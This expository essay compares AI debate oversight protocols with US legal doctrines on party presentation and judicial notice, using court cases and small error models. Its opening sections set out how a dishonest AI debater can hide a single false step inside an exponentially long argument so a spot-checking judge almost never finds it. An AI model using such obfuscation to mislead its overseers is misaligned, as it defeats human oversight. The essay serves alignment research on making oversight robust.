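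The same trick works without cryptography. To defend a false conclusion *F*, Alice picks a related claim *A* that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, and Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether *A* is true. Alice can support each assertion in a similar way, which doubles the number of steps but still leaves only one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false one.

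Changing what knowledge the judge may use doesn't solve this problem. A record-only judge sees a plausible step that the opponent cannot refute. A free-use judge can compare the step with its memory, but the debaters, who usually know more, couldn't find the error. The judge could reject the argument if it already knew the answer to the original question, but then it would have little need for the debate.

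Honest debaters, too, have to make long and delicate arguments, so a judge cannot safely distrust all of them. An expert may be confident of an answer from experience with similar problems but still need a long chain of steps to justify it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano describe two honest physics arguments that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side on the final claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident, which they say is probably unreasonable.

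Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) respond by giving Bob an easier job. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach one that the human judge decides directly. In each round, Alice gains and Bob loses if his new estimates don't fit his previous one and she correctly predicted the direction of the discrepancy. In the last round, the judge's answer takes the place of the new estimates.

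Suppose Alice's argument has ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she hides an error in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Bob can therefore win by being suitably uncertain, without finding the error.

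The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. To win, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one that small errors in the sub-claims are unlikely to overturn. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. For a proof with 100 essential steps, ρ is 100. Bob can defeat such a proof by casting a little doubt on each step, even if every step is correct, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical claims to Lean. Their guarantee also applies on average, so debaters have a reason to answer honestly on most questions, but the judge may still reach the wrong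 verdict in some debates.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee for the same kinds of problems by having Bob make spot checks. If Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, he can demonstrate this and win at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, weighted by how much the conclusion depends on it. When Alice is lying, he has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of picking a false sub-claim. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in a single debate, and about 190 repetitions raise that to 95 percent. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, an exhaustive check would require judging 970,299 of them.

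Bob no longer needs to know which sub-claims are false, but the human judge still has to be right about the last sub-claim. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better as long as human judgement is a black box that the others can only query. They say that getting around this limit with the classical methods would essentially require someone to "read the code" behind human judgement.

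### Debaters who must guess what the judge knows

Most of these protocols rely on debaters who can predict the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) argue that language models already know a lot about human judgement and will learn more in training, though they concede that it may be too much to assume perfect prediction. Each debater chooses what to say based on how the judge is likely to react, as interested parties do in economists' models of persuasion.

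A record-only judge is fairly easy to predict because the debaters can see everything it is allowed to rely on, whereas they can't see a free-use judge's memory. In the leap-year debate, Bob might know the rule about century years but leave it out to save words, expecting the judge to know it too. If the judge doesn't, he may lose the debate. An honest Alice might use up her words proving things the judge already accepts and never address the one point it is wrong about.

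A judge's own knowledge can deter a debater from lying. In a made-up example, Alice has a 30 percent chance of winning honestly, but she has thought of a falsehood that her opponent, Bob, will certainly miss. If the judge considers only the arguments presented, the falsehood always wins. If the judge can also use its own knowledge and catches 60 percent of such falsehoods, lying wins 40 percent of the time, so Alice still does better by lying. Honesty becomes the better strategy once the judge catches more than 70 percent. But this deterrent depends on Alice not knowing which facts the judge knows, and repeated training against the same judge can teach her that.

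### A small error model

A simple model can show when the judge's knowledge does more good than harm. Suppose a decisive falsehood goes unchallenged in a share *u* of debates. A record-only judge gets all of these wrong and, to keep things simple, all the others right. A free-use judge catches the falsehood with probability *k*. In the remaining debates, it wrongly overrides the right side with probability *e*, because something it remembers is false or doesn't apply. The error rates are:

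Record-only: *u*

Free use: *u*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *u*)*e*

The numbers below are invented.

| *u* | *k* | *e* | Record-only error | Free-use error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

With *u* = 0.10 and *k* = 0.6, free use is better if *e* is 0.05 and worse if it is 0.08. The two designs perform equally when *e* = *uk*/(1 − *u*), or about 0.067. A fairly low rate of wrongful overrides can cancel out the benefit because there are nine sound debates for every bad one. At the break-even point, half of the verdict changes caused by the judge's knowledge are correct, which is the same threshold as for *p* in the leap-year and library examples.

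The model uses the same *u* for both judges, which may understate the error under free use. If debaters leave out rebuttals because they expect the judge to know them, *u* will rise. An increase from 0.10 to 0.15 under free use would raise the error in the table's top row from 0.085 to 0.1025, slightly above the record-only judge's error.

Obfuscated arguments push *k* towards zero, and when *k* is zero, free use can only add errors. Progress in AI may lower *k* more generally. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier research on simple oversight protocols and concluded that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A fall in *k* from 0.6 to 0.2 would reverse the result in the top row.

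## Deciding only on what the parties present

American appeals judges sometimes notice a decisive point that neither side has raised. They should usually not rule on it, because the principle of party presentation makes the parties responsible for raising issues and providing evidence. This is the closest thing in law to requiring AI debate judges to decide only on the arguments presented. The U.S. Supreme Court has enforced the principle even against a court that had spotted a real mistake.

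### Judges who decided a different case

A federal court in Minnesota sentenced Michael Greenlaw, a member of a gang that sold crack cocaine, to 442 months in prison. The judge had given him ten years on a count for which the law required at least 25. The prosecutors objected but did not appeal. Greenlaw appealed, arguing for a total sentence of 15 years. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, rejected his arguments, noticed the trial judge's mistake and ordered another 15 years, for a total of 622 months.

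In *Greenlaw v. United States* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out an increase in Greenlaw's sentence because the government had never appealed for one. Congress had left senior Justice Department officials to decide which sentences to appeal, and a court could not make that choice for them. If courts could raise sentences without a government appeal, defendants would also have no warning that they risked a longer sentence by appealing. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Michael Greenlaw* (2008) then restored his original 442-month sentence, although the judges knew it was shorter than the law allowed.

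Evelyn Sineneng-Smith ran an immigration consultancy in California. She charged each client $6,800 to apply for a programme whose deadline she knew they had missed, and collected more than $3.3 million. A jury convicted her of encouraging people to stay in the country illegally for financial gain. She told the Ninth Circuit that the statute did not cover her conduct and that, if it did, it violated her own right to free speech. After hearing both sides, the judges invited three outside organisations to argue questions the judges had written. One question was whether the statute was overbroad, meaning that it prohibited so much lawful speech by other people that it was invalid for everyone. At the new hearing, the organisations had 20 minutes and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer had 10. The court then struck down the statute.

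In *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously called this a "takeover of the appeal" and sent the case back. Sineneng-Smith's lawyer had by then adopted the overbreadth argument, but the Court gave that no weight, asking, "How could she do otherwise?" The Ninth Circuit then upheld Sineneng-Smith's convictions. Another defendant later raised overbreadth himself, and in *United States v. Hansen* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected the argument by reading the statute narrowly.

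Jeremiah Sweeney was tried in Maryland for killing a bystander about 75 yards away, and the jury had to decide whether he could have fired the shot from where he stood. One juror visited the scene and told the others about it. The judge dismissed that juror, and both sides agreed to continue with the other eleven, who convicted Sweeney. He later claimed that his lawyer should have asked to question the rest of the jury. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on a much broader ground, that the combined failures of juror, judge and lawyer had denied him an impartial jury and the right to confront the witnesses against him. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed because Sweeney had never made that claim and the state had never had a chance to address it.

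Six months later the Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit again. An association of immigration judges had challenged a rule that they must get approval before giving speeches about their work. The association accepted that Congress sends most complaints by federal employees to a review board before any court, and argued only that its own complaints were of a different kind. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, but then asked whether the board still worked as Congress had intended, since the President had removed two of its members and it lacked a quorum. In *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges*, which appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 26 May, the Court again objected that neither side could address the Fourth Circuit's theory. Justice Thomas, writing separately, quotes the Fourth Circuit's defense of "taking notice of items in the public record",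 a practice that makes it a free-use judge in the terms of AI debate.

These decisions raise two separate objections. In *Clark* and *Margolin*, the appeals court surprised the parties, which it could have avoided by asking them for further arguments. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the parties were free to respond, but the Supreme Court still objected because the judges had replaced the parties' case with their own. A notice-and-reply judge would avoid surprising the parties but could still replace their case with its own.

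Lawyers disagree about how far the rule extends. In *The Sineneng-Smith Doctrine*, Pohlman (2022) sets out four readings, from a strong one that covers any new legal theory to a very weak one that covers only overbreadth. The weaker readings are now hard to defend, because *Margolin* depended on how a statute about employment complaints was working.

### What a court may do unprompted

The rule is "supple, not ironclad", according to *Sineneng-Smith*. A court may, for example, correct an obvious miscalculation of a filing deadline, and it has more freedom to help people who have no lawyer. It must check that it has jurisdiction, the legal power to hear the case, even if both sides would rather it didn't. *Party Subordinance in Federal Litigation* (2015) calls this exception so entrenched that it implies the opposite rule for everything else. *Federal Courts and the Party Presentation Doctrine*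 (Shatz, 2024) adds that courts can ask for extra briefs on a neglected issue, or appoint an outside lawyer to defend a ruling that the winning side has abandoned. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 201, courts can also accept certain indisputable facts without proof.

Judges are also free to find the law for themselves. 600 Camp's *Oh buoy, it's the party-presentation principle* (2024) quotes Judge Oldham, who thought it absurd that a judge might be "somehow disabled from reading" a case or statute that the parties had not cited. The parties decide which legal question to ask, but they can't make the court answer it wrongly by leaving out a precedent. For an AI judge, the nearest equivalent to the law is its knowledge of how to judge, such as what counts as a valid proof or why a correlation may not show a cause. Even a record-only judge can notice a circular argument that neither debater points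 out.

It is often unclear whether a party has presented a point. In one Ninth Circuit case that Shatz describes, the majority found a claim in some badly written briefs, and the dissenting judge accused his colleagues of constructing it themselves. An AI judge would face the same difficulty if, in the debate about the date function, Bob said only that "the calendar logic looks unreliable". He would arguably have raised the leap-year error, but his statement may be too vague to count.

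Anderson (2022), in *The Principle of Party Presentation*, proposes that a judge first ask whether the law requires, forbids or permits raising a new issue. If the law only permits it, the judge should explain which interests of the courts outweigh the parties' interest in controlling their case. It is not enough for the judge to think they have a better theory. Little, in *Party presentation*, a December 2025 commentary on *Clark*, wants judges to have more room to intervene. He points out that a federal rule lets courts correct plain errors nobody has brought to their attention, and that lawyers differ in skill and resources. If judges can never intervene, a client may go to prison because a weak lawyer forgot to raise an issue. But Little agrees that the Fourth Circuit should have let the state respond before ordering a new trial.

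Courts are less strict about where they get facts than these cases suggest. Appellate judges are supposed to rely on the facts established at trial, but *The Adversarial Myth* (Gorod, 2011) describes how often they do their own research or take factual claims from briefs by outside groups. During a hearing on an Arizona campaign finance law, Chief Justice Roberts said he had checked a state commission's website that morning to learn the law's purpose. The lawyer defending the law began to answer, but another justice interrupted him. That lawyer at least knew about the research, whereas in many cases the parties never find out what a judge has looked up.

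To explain this, Gorod distinguishes two kinds of fact. Adjudicative facts concern the particular dispute, such as who fired the gun, and the parties usually know them best. Legislative facts concern the world in general. The parties may have no special knowledge of these, so judges are tempted to look elsewhere, and the American system has few procedures for testing what they find. For example, the trial court that struck down California's ban on same-sex marriage made over eighty findings, including some about how children fare with same-sex parents. A higher court was free to replace these with its own research, even though it would not hear witnesses as the trial court had.

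### Five reasons for leaving the case to the parties

One reason to decide only on what the parties present is to keep the judge neutral. A judge who thinks of an argument for one side has a stake in it and may judge it too kindly. *Clark* compares courts to baseball umpires, who call balls and strikes but do not get a turn at bat. This concern applies more to raising new issues than to supplying facts. Searching Alice's code for new bugs puts the judge on Bob's side in a way that remembering 2100 is not a leap year does not.

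A second reason is that the parties should have a chance to answer whatever decides the case. This applies equally whether the judge remembers a fact or looks it up.

The parties may also have better information. They were there when the events happened, and each has a strong motive to find whatever helps its case. Gorod's distinction limits this argument, since a driver who has been in a car crash learns about that crash but not about road safety in general.

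Deciding only on what the parties present also respects their autonomy, because people are entitled to decide what to fight about. In *Greenlaw*, the government could choose not to seek a longer sentence, and Sineneng-Smith could choose to defend her own speech instead of other people's. A court that overrides such choices takes them away from the parties, even if its ruling is correct.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a psychological reason. In *Professional Responsibility* (1958), a report for the American legal profession, he and Randall wrote that when one person both investigates a dispute and decides it, the evidence soon starts to resemble something the investigator has seen before. The investigator labels the case accordingly and reads the remaining evidence in that light. They thought opposing advocates were the only effective way of combating this tendency "to judge too swiftly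 in terms of the familiar", since each advocate keeps one interpretation under consideration until the judge has heard the best case for it.

Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested the idea in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). They asked students to judge a fictional assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Some of the students had first read about similar cases that led them to expect guilt. Everyone then heard the same facts, either from two people representing opposite sides or from a single presenter. Students who expected guilt were less influenced by that expectation when they heard two opposing presenters.

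This supports Fuller, but only on a narrow point. The researchers supplied all the facts, so the experiment cannot show whether opposing lawyers would have found or distorted them. It also compared one presenter with two, but did not vary whether judges could use their background knowledge. The students kept their expectations, and the opposing presentation reduced the effect of those expectations. The experiment is therefore better evidence for having two debaters than for restricting the judge. This benefit may not extend to language models, since Carro and colleagues report that debate corrects the judgments of humans but not those of weaker AI models.

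### When rivals reveal the truth

Economists have worked out when an uninformed judge can safely rely on what interested parties choose to tell it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts study a decision-maker who hears from people who know the facts and care about the outcome. These people can withhold information but cannot lie. For example, a company can leave a safety test out of its report but cannot forge one.

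With only one interested party, the decision-maker needs to be sophisticated. Suppose a seller says nothing about a car's accident history. A sceptical buyer reasons that the seller would have shown a clean record if there were one, and assumes the worst. Knowing this, sellers with anything better than the worst history have a reason to disclose it. But the buyer needs the background knowledge that accident records exist and that the seller could have produced one.

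Competition between the parties can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication. Milgrom and Roberts show that even a naive judge, who believes whatever the disclosed facts suggest, will reach the decision a fully informed judge would make, provided that for every wrong decision at least one party prefers the right one and can prove the facts that lead to it. That party will disclose those facts if the judge is about to decide wrongly, so the process can end only at the right decision.

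A debate between two answers always meets the condition about preferences, because whenever the wrong answer is ahead, the other debater wants to change the judge's mind. The conditions about knowledge and proof are harder to meet. In the leap-year debate, Bob wanted to win but missed the rule about century years, so his motive didn't help the judge. Even if he had known the rule, Alice could have denied it, because AI debaters can lie in a way that the parties in the model cannot. Verified quotations and machine-checked proofs bring a debate closer to the model. Without them, a naive judge has no protection against a confident false claim, even if the other debater strongly opposes it.

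### How debating contests instruct their judges

Competitive debating also has judges who try to decide only on the record. In American policy debate, a style in which school and university teams argue about government policy, many judges describe themselves as *tabula rasa*, Latin for "blank slate". They try to set aside their own opinions and knowledge and let the debaters establish what is true and even how to decide the round. If a team does not answer an opponent's argument, the judge treats it as conceded. The word "intervention" in Prasad and Nguyen's prompt is a term from the policy debate community.

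The usual objection is that absurd arguments win if nobody answers them. Policy debaters are well known for claiming that some modest reform would set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. If an opponent runs out of time before answering this claim, a strict blank-slate judge treats it as conceded. This gives debaters a reason to make many weak arguments quickly in the hope that the other side will miss one.

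The World Universities Debating Championship instead asks judges to assess the debate as an ordinary intelligent voter would, someone who follows the news and is open to persuasion but has no expert knowledge. A judge who is an economist must set aside her expertise, but she need not accept that Paris is the capital of Germany just because the other team forgot to object. This standard prevents the most absurd decisions and still stops judges from deciding on technical points the debaters could not have expected. It doesn't help with the leap-year rule, which only some ordinary intelligent voters know.

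Debate contests can tolerate blank-slate judging better than AI debate can, because their purpose is to find out who debated better. A team that leaves a silly claim unchallenged has debated badly, so it deserves to lose. Someone using AI debate to check software needs to know whether the software works, and learning which debater performed better doesn't help them.

### Which reasons apply to AI debaters

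The autonomy argument does not carry over to AI debate, because Alice and Bob usually argue for answers that a developer assigned to them and have no case of their own for the judge to take away. The person with an interest in the outcome is whoever asked the question, and they would normally want the judge to mention a decisive point. AI debate therefore has no equivalent of the government's right in *Greenlaw* to leave a mistake alone, which removes much of the support for limiting which issues a judge may raise.

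Neutrality matters less for an AI judge than for a court, because the designer can split the work between copies of the judge. One copy could look for issues the debaters missed, and another, which had no part in finding them, could decide after hearing both sides. The second copy might still give too much credit to points written in its own style, so this would need testing.

The chance to answer matters as much in AI debate as in court. In the library example, Bob could have corrected the judge's outdated memory, but he didn't know that he needed to. Bob is a program with no right to a hearing, but the judge still missed the correction.

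In April 2025, John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside a decision by an arbitrator, a private judge whose decisions courts rarely overturn. The arbitrator had ruled against him in a consumer claim against Valve, which runs the online games store Steam. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, he alleged that the arbitrator had handed part of the decision to AI and had relied on facts that were untrue and not in the record. LaPaglia wanted a different result, and human arbitrators also make things up or misremember. But if the arbitrator did rely on facts outside the record, that would be serious whether a person or an AI wrote the decision, because LaPaglia could not dispute them before the arbitrator decided.

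The argument from better information applies only partly to AI debate. Debaters are usually more capable than the judge and may have sources it lacks. But *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which describes experiments with Claude models, notes that the two debaters are usually the same underlying system, prompted to argue against itself. This solves Little's problem of unequal lawyers, though it also means both sides have the same gaps in their knowledge.

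Using two copies of the same model as debaters can help or hurt, depending on whether a false claim is a lie or a mistake. If Alice knows that her claim is false, Bob probably knows it too, since he learned from the same training data. Two copies should therefore be good at exposing each other's lies. If Alice is sincerely mistaken, Bob probably shares the mistake and will not think to challenge it. Two lawyers with different educations would be more likely to catch each other's errors.

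A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose each debater lacks the decisive fact in 10 percent of debates. If their gaps are independent, both lack it in only 1 percent of debates. If they are identical copies, both lack it in 10 percent. Suppose also that a false claim decides the debate whenever both debaters lack the fact, so that these percentages are *u*, the share of debates with an unchallenged falsehood in the earlier error model. With *k* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.05, the two kinds of judge compare as follows:

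| Debaters | *u* | Record-only error | Free-use error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent gaps | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0535 |
| Identical gaps | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.085 |

With independent debaters, the judge should not use its own memory to decide, because the opponent will catch nearly every error and the judge's own mistakes would do more harm than good. The judge's memory becomes useful when the debaters are identical, but only if it differs from theirs. A judge built from the same model as the debaters would probably share their gaps, and if it caught only 20 percent of their shared errors instead of 60, the free-use error would rise to 0.125. Using debaters from different developers would reduce shared gaps, though models trained on much of the same internet text will still have some in common.

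### When the record is not enough

A judge confined to the record needs a rule for when the record does not settle the question. Courts use the burden of proof, which determines in advance which side then loses. In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant must show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The judge can reach a verdict without adding any facts, because a gap in the evidence counts against the side with the burden of proof.

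This rule changes the result in the leap-year debate. Suppose Alice has the burden of showing that the function works. She offered no evidence that 2100 is a leap year, so a record-only judge can find that she hasn't proved her case, even though Bob never challenged the claim. The judge reaches the correct verdict without needing to know the rule about century years. In the library debate, Alice would have to show that the function her program calls exists in the current version. She can't, so she correctly loses that debate too.

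Under the debate-contest convention that unanswered claims are conceded, Alice wins the leap-year debate whichever side has the burden of proof. A designer who wants the burden to affect the outcome therefore has to tell the judge that a claim needs support even if nobody disputes it.

Deciding only on what the parties present puts correct answers at a disadvantage when they are hard to support. If Alice's function is sound but she has only 150 words per round, she can't prove every fact about the calendar. Bob could demand evidence for each one, including that June has 30 days. The judge needs common sense to decide which demands are reasonable, and so still uses some background knowledge. Which side should have to prove its case also depends on which mistake is worse. Someone approving software for a hospital would rather reject a sound program than accept a faulty one, so the side defending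 the program should have to prove it. When two historians disagree about a date, neither side is an obvious choice.

Another option is to let the judge declare the debate undecided when neither side has made a clear case. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* includes this in its research plan and presents it as a partial answer to obfuscated arguments. A judge that states probabilities, as in the experiments by Michael and colleagues, can do something similar by reporting 50 percent for each side.

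In training, the developer has to decide how to score an undecided debate. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and Bob is defending a wrong answer with a 20 percent chance of winning. If each side scores 0.5 for an undecided verdict, Bob does better by confusing the judge than by arguing if he can get that verdict more than 40 percent of the time, even if he loses the rest. If both sides score 0, he has no reason to seek an undecided verdict. But the debate is then no longer zero-sum, and both debaters would benefit from persuading the judge to pick a winner, whether or not the record supports one.

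AI judges may also fail to use the option. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested models as fact-checkers. Each model received a claim with evidence that people had collected, and could label the claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, four recent models picked a side between 21.3 and 48.0 percent of the time, even though the instructions described the conflicting label in detail, told them not to reduce such cases to one side, and gave three examples. When Xu named the four labels without this guidance, the rates rose to between 59.3 and 64.4 percent.

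One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. An earlier panel of three models read both parts of the evidence and declared the claim refuted with an average confidence of 0.96. That panel was about as likely to pick a side when evidence was missing (6 of 35 claims) as when it conflicted (28 of 150).

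These were not debates, and the rates depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu could not confirm independently. A debate judge has a different task, because a debate contains opposing arguments even when one side is plainly right. The judge must decide whether the support for those arguments is really balanced, and it cannot infer that from the disagreement alone. Still, the models Xu tested often did not withhold a verdict even though they had clear permission to, so a judge that decides only on the record may also give a verdict when the record is too thin.

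Part of the problem seems to be in how the models get from the evidence to a verdict. In a separate conversation, Xu asked the models only whether the evidence materially supported both sides. Each of the two models with valid results on this test answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which it had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12 percent of those it had decided correctly. A debate designer could copy this by asking a fresh instance of the judge whether the record settles the question before asking who won. If the answer is no, the debaters can have another round on the missing point. Appeals courts do much the same when they order the parties to brief an issue, a practice that *Supplementing Supplemental Briefing* examines. Another round between two AI systems takes minutes instead of months.

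## Judicial notice: using undisputed facts without proof

When a fact is missing from the record, a court can sometimes take judicial notice of it instead of sending the parties away to fill the gap. American federal courts do this under *Rule 201* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Fewer facts qualify under the rule than with a notice-and-reply judge, but the rule requires less warning to the parties.

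### What Rule 201 allows

A court may notice a fact only if nobody could reasonably dispute it, either because people in the court's area generally know it or because the court can readily establish it from a source whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. The calendar rule for century years easily qualifies on the second ground, even in a town where hardly anyone knows it. A judge may not notice a fact just because she happens to know it.

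The judge can take judicial notice without being asked and at any stage, including on appeal. The judge must take it if one side asks and supplies the necessary information. *Why Trial Lawyers Should Take Greater Notice of Rule 201* (Notter, 2025) recommends it to lawyers as an underused shortcut.

A party who asks in time has a right to be heard on whether the court should take judicial notice of a fact and on what exactly that fact is. But the court doesn't have to warn the parties first. The committee that drafted the rule accepted this, partly because judges often fail to recognise that they are taking judicial notice. A party who learns of it only afterwards can still ask for a hearing.

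In a civil trial, the judge must tell the jury to treat the noticed fact as conclusive, and the jury can't hear evidence against it. In a criminal trial, the jury may reject the fact. The Ninth Circuit's *2.4 Judicial Notice*, a model instruction for criminal trials, has the judge tell jurors that they may accept the fact but "are not required to do so". The Supreme Court's original draft made noticed facts binding in both kinds of trial. A House of Representatives committee changed the rule for criminal trials because it thought ordering a jury to accept a fact was contrary to the spirit of the right to trial by jury.

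The criminal version suits an AI judge better, since a language model's memory is less reliable than an almanac. Kenneth Culp Davis, the law professor on whose work the drafters drew most, would have gone further and made judicial notice a matter of convenience, with fair procedure as the safeguard. He thought a fair trial depends on each side's chance to meet damaging material with evidence, cross-examination and argument. The drafters instead required near-certainty, which relies mostly on the judge to pick safe facts. Davis's approach relies on the parties to catch the judge's mistakes. That is a reason to prefer it for an AI judge, because a language model can state a false claim as confidently as a true one.

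### Facts about the case and facts about the world

Gorod's distinction between adjudicative and legislative facts also comes from Davis, who introduced the terms in a 1942 article (Dyk, 2023). Courts need legislative facts to decide what the law should be. Larsen (2012) gives the example of whether segregated schools stigmatise African American children. No statute or precedent can answer that question, and it isn't about one particular case.

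Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts. To explain why, its drafters cite *Hawkins v. United States* (1958), in which the Supreme Court kept an old rule that stopped one spouse from testifying against the other. The Court reasoned that such testimony would probably destroy almost any marriage. That factual claim is disputable, but the Court could hardly have considered the rule without some view on it. Davis warned that judge-made law "would stop growing" if judges could consider only indisputable facts. The drafters therefore set no standard of certainty for legislative facts and required no notice beyond the usual exchange of arguments.

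They also left out the facts that people use to understand evidence. When a witness says "car", everyone in court assumes the witness means an automobile, not a railway carriage, and that it probably has four wheels and an engine. Davis estimated that every case involves hundreds or thousands of facts like this. Even these can decide a case. In 1932 the highest court in Illinois held that prosecutors had not shown that a crime took place in the right county, because a witness had given the address as 7956 South Chicago Avenue without naming the city. The court would not take judicial notice that this was in Chicago. In a later case, about 8900 South Anthony Avenue, the same court accepted that a witness testifying in Chicago who gives a local address will usually leave out the city.

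The reason for exempting legislative facts doesn't carry over to AI debate, because a debate judge doesn't make law. Debaters also often disagree about general facts, such as calendar rules and drug doses, so a notice-and-reply judge should have to announce those too. The judge can't announce everything it assumes, so a workable limit is to announce a fact only if the verdict would be different without it. By that test, the meaning of "car" needs no announcement in most debates, but the custom about Chicago addresses did need one.

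### Judges who look things up

Most American states have adopted an American Bar Association (ABA) model rule that restricts judges' own research. The American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018) quotes the rule, 2.9(C), under which a judge "shall not investigate facts in a matter independently" and may consider only the evidence and facts that qualify for judicial notice. An official comment extends the rule to electronic information. One reason is that online material may be biased, false or gone the next day.

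The ABA applied the rule to internet searches in Formal Opinion 478 (2017). Judges may look for legal precedents that neither side cited, according to the ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?*, but generally not for facts about the parties or the subject of the case. The opinion's first guideline for judges tempted to search is to ask whether they need the information to decide the case, according to the American Inns of Court's *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges’ Use of Internet for Factual Research*. The ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* reports that judges who want to take judicial notice of court records must tell the parties, and that judges can't avoid the ban by having a clerk search for them. A designer who bars an AI judge from searching would likewise have to stop it from asking another model to search.

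Officials at government agencies decide huge numbers of disputes about matters such as disability benefits, often in a field they know well. Under what lawyers call official notice, they can rely on facts from their own expertise that a court could not treat as indisputable. But the Administrative Procedure Act gives a party who asks in time "an opportunity to show the contrary", so the party can answer the noticed fact with evidence. This makes official notice closer to what Davis wanted than Rule 201 is.

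This works less well when the official lacks real expertise. The notes to Rule 201 cite several cases that cast doubt on whether officials with no medical training should use medical textbooks to decide disability claims. More recently, parties have objected when officials looked at a party's website, a local news story or an obituary. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Adjudicators’ Information Access in the Internet Age* (2020) reports that such challenges sometimes succeed. A language model has been trained on many medical textbooks, but the debate's designers may not know in which fields to let it rely on its own knowledge as an expert would.

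### Heartburn medicine and the only expert

Jeffrey Rowe, a prisoner in Indiana, took Zantac for acid reflux. In 2011 the prison confiscated his pills and began giving them to him at 9:30 in the morning and 9:30 at night. It served meals at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., so he ate each meal six and a half hours after a pill. Later the staff gave him no Zantac for a month. Rowe sued without a lawyer. The only expert evidence came from William Wolfe, a prison doctor and one of the defendants, who swore that the timing did not matter because each pill worked for twelve hours. The trial judge dismissed the case.

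In the Seventh Circuit's *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015), Judge Posner revived the claim about medical care. He had consulted websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the drug's manufacturer, which advised taking Zantac 30 to 60 minutes before eating to prevent symptoms. He had also looked up Wolfe and found that he specialized in preventive medicine, not diseases of the gut.

Judge Hamilton dissented on the timing of the pills. The Indiana Lawyer's *Prisoner’s Zantac lawsuit gives federal judges heartburn* quotes him calling the research "an unprecedented departure from the proper role of an appellate court" and reports his objection that the majority used medical websites to contradict the only expert. Posner maintained that he had relied first on Rowe's own statements, the gap in his treatment and the contradictions in Wolfe's evidence, and only last on "cautious, limited Internet research",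 as the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2016) quotes him. Judge Rovner agreed with the result but thought the outside facts unnecessary. Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit* reports that the full court then split 4–4 on whether to rehear the case, so the decision stood.

Posner had a real problem. Rowe had no realistic way to find an expert of his own, and the law sets a high bar for judicial notice and a low one for evidence that the other side can cross-examine. The ABA Journal's *Dissenter blasts Posner's Internet research in inmate's suit over acid reflux treatment* quotes Posner asking, "is there no room for anything in between?" But Hamilton was right about the procedure. Anyone could confirm that the manufacturer gave this advice, but whether it proved Wolfe wrong was a separate question, and Wolfe might have had a response. The court could have sent both sides the web pages and asked for comments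 before it ruled.

The prison staff in *Rowe* could still answer later, because the decision only allowed the case to continue. An AI debate usually ends with the verdict, so the debaters have to see any fact the judge plans to notice before then. *Rowe* also shows why the judge should word a notice narrowly. "The manufacturer advises taking the pill before meals" is much safer than "the timing of the pills was wrong".

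### Asking ChatGPT what everyone knows

One afternoon in September 2023, Niya Ross left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car in Washington, D.C., for about an hour and twenty minutes with the windows open a few inches. The trial judge took judicial notice of a National Weather Service printout showing that the temperature reached 98°F (37°C) that day, a standard use of the procedure. But nobody had measured the temperature inside the car, and the animal control officer testified that the dog "looked fine" after firefighters let her out. The judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty. On appeal, the government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in those conditions.

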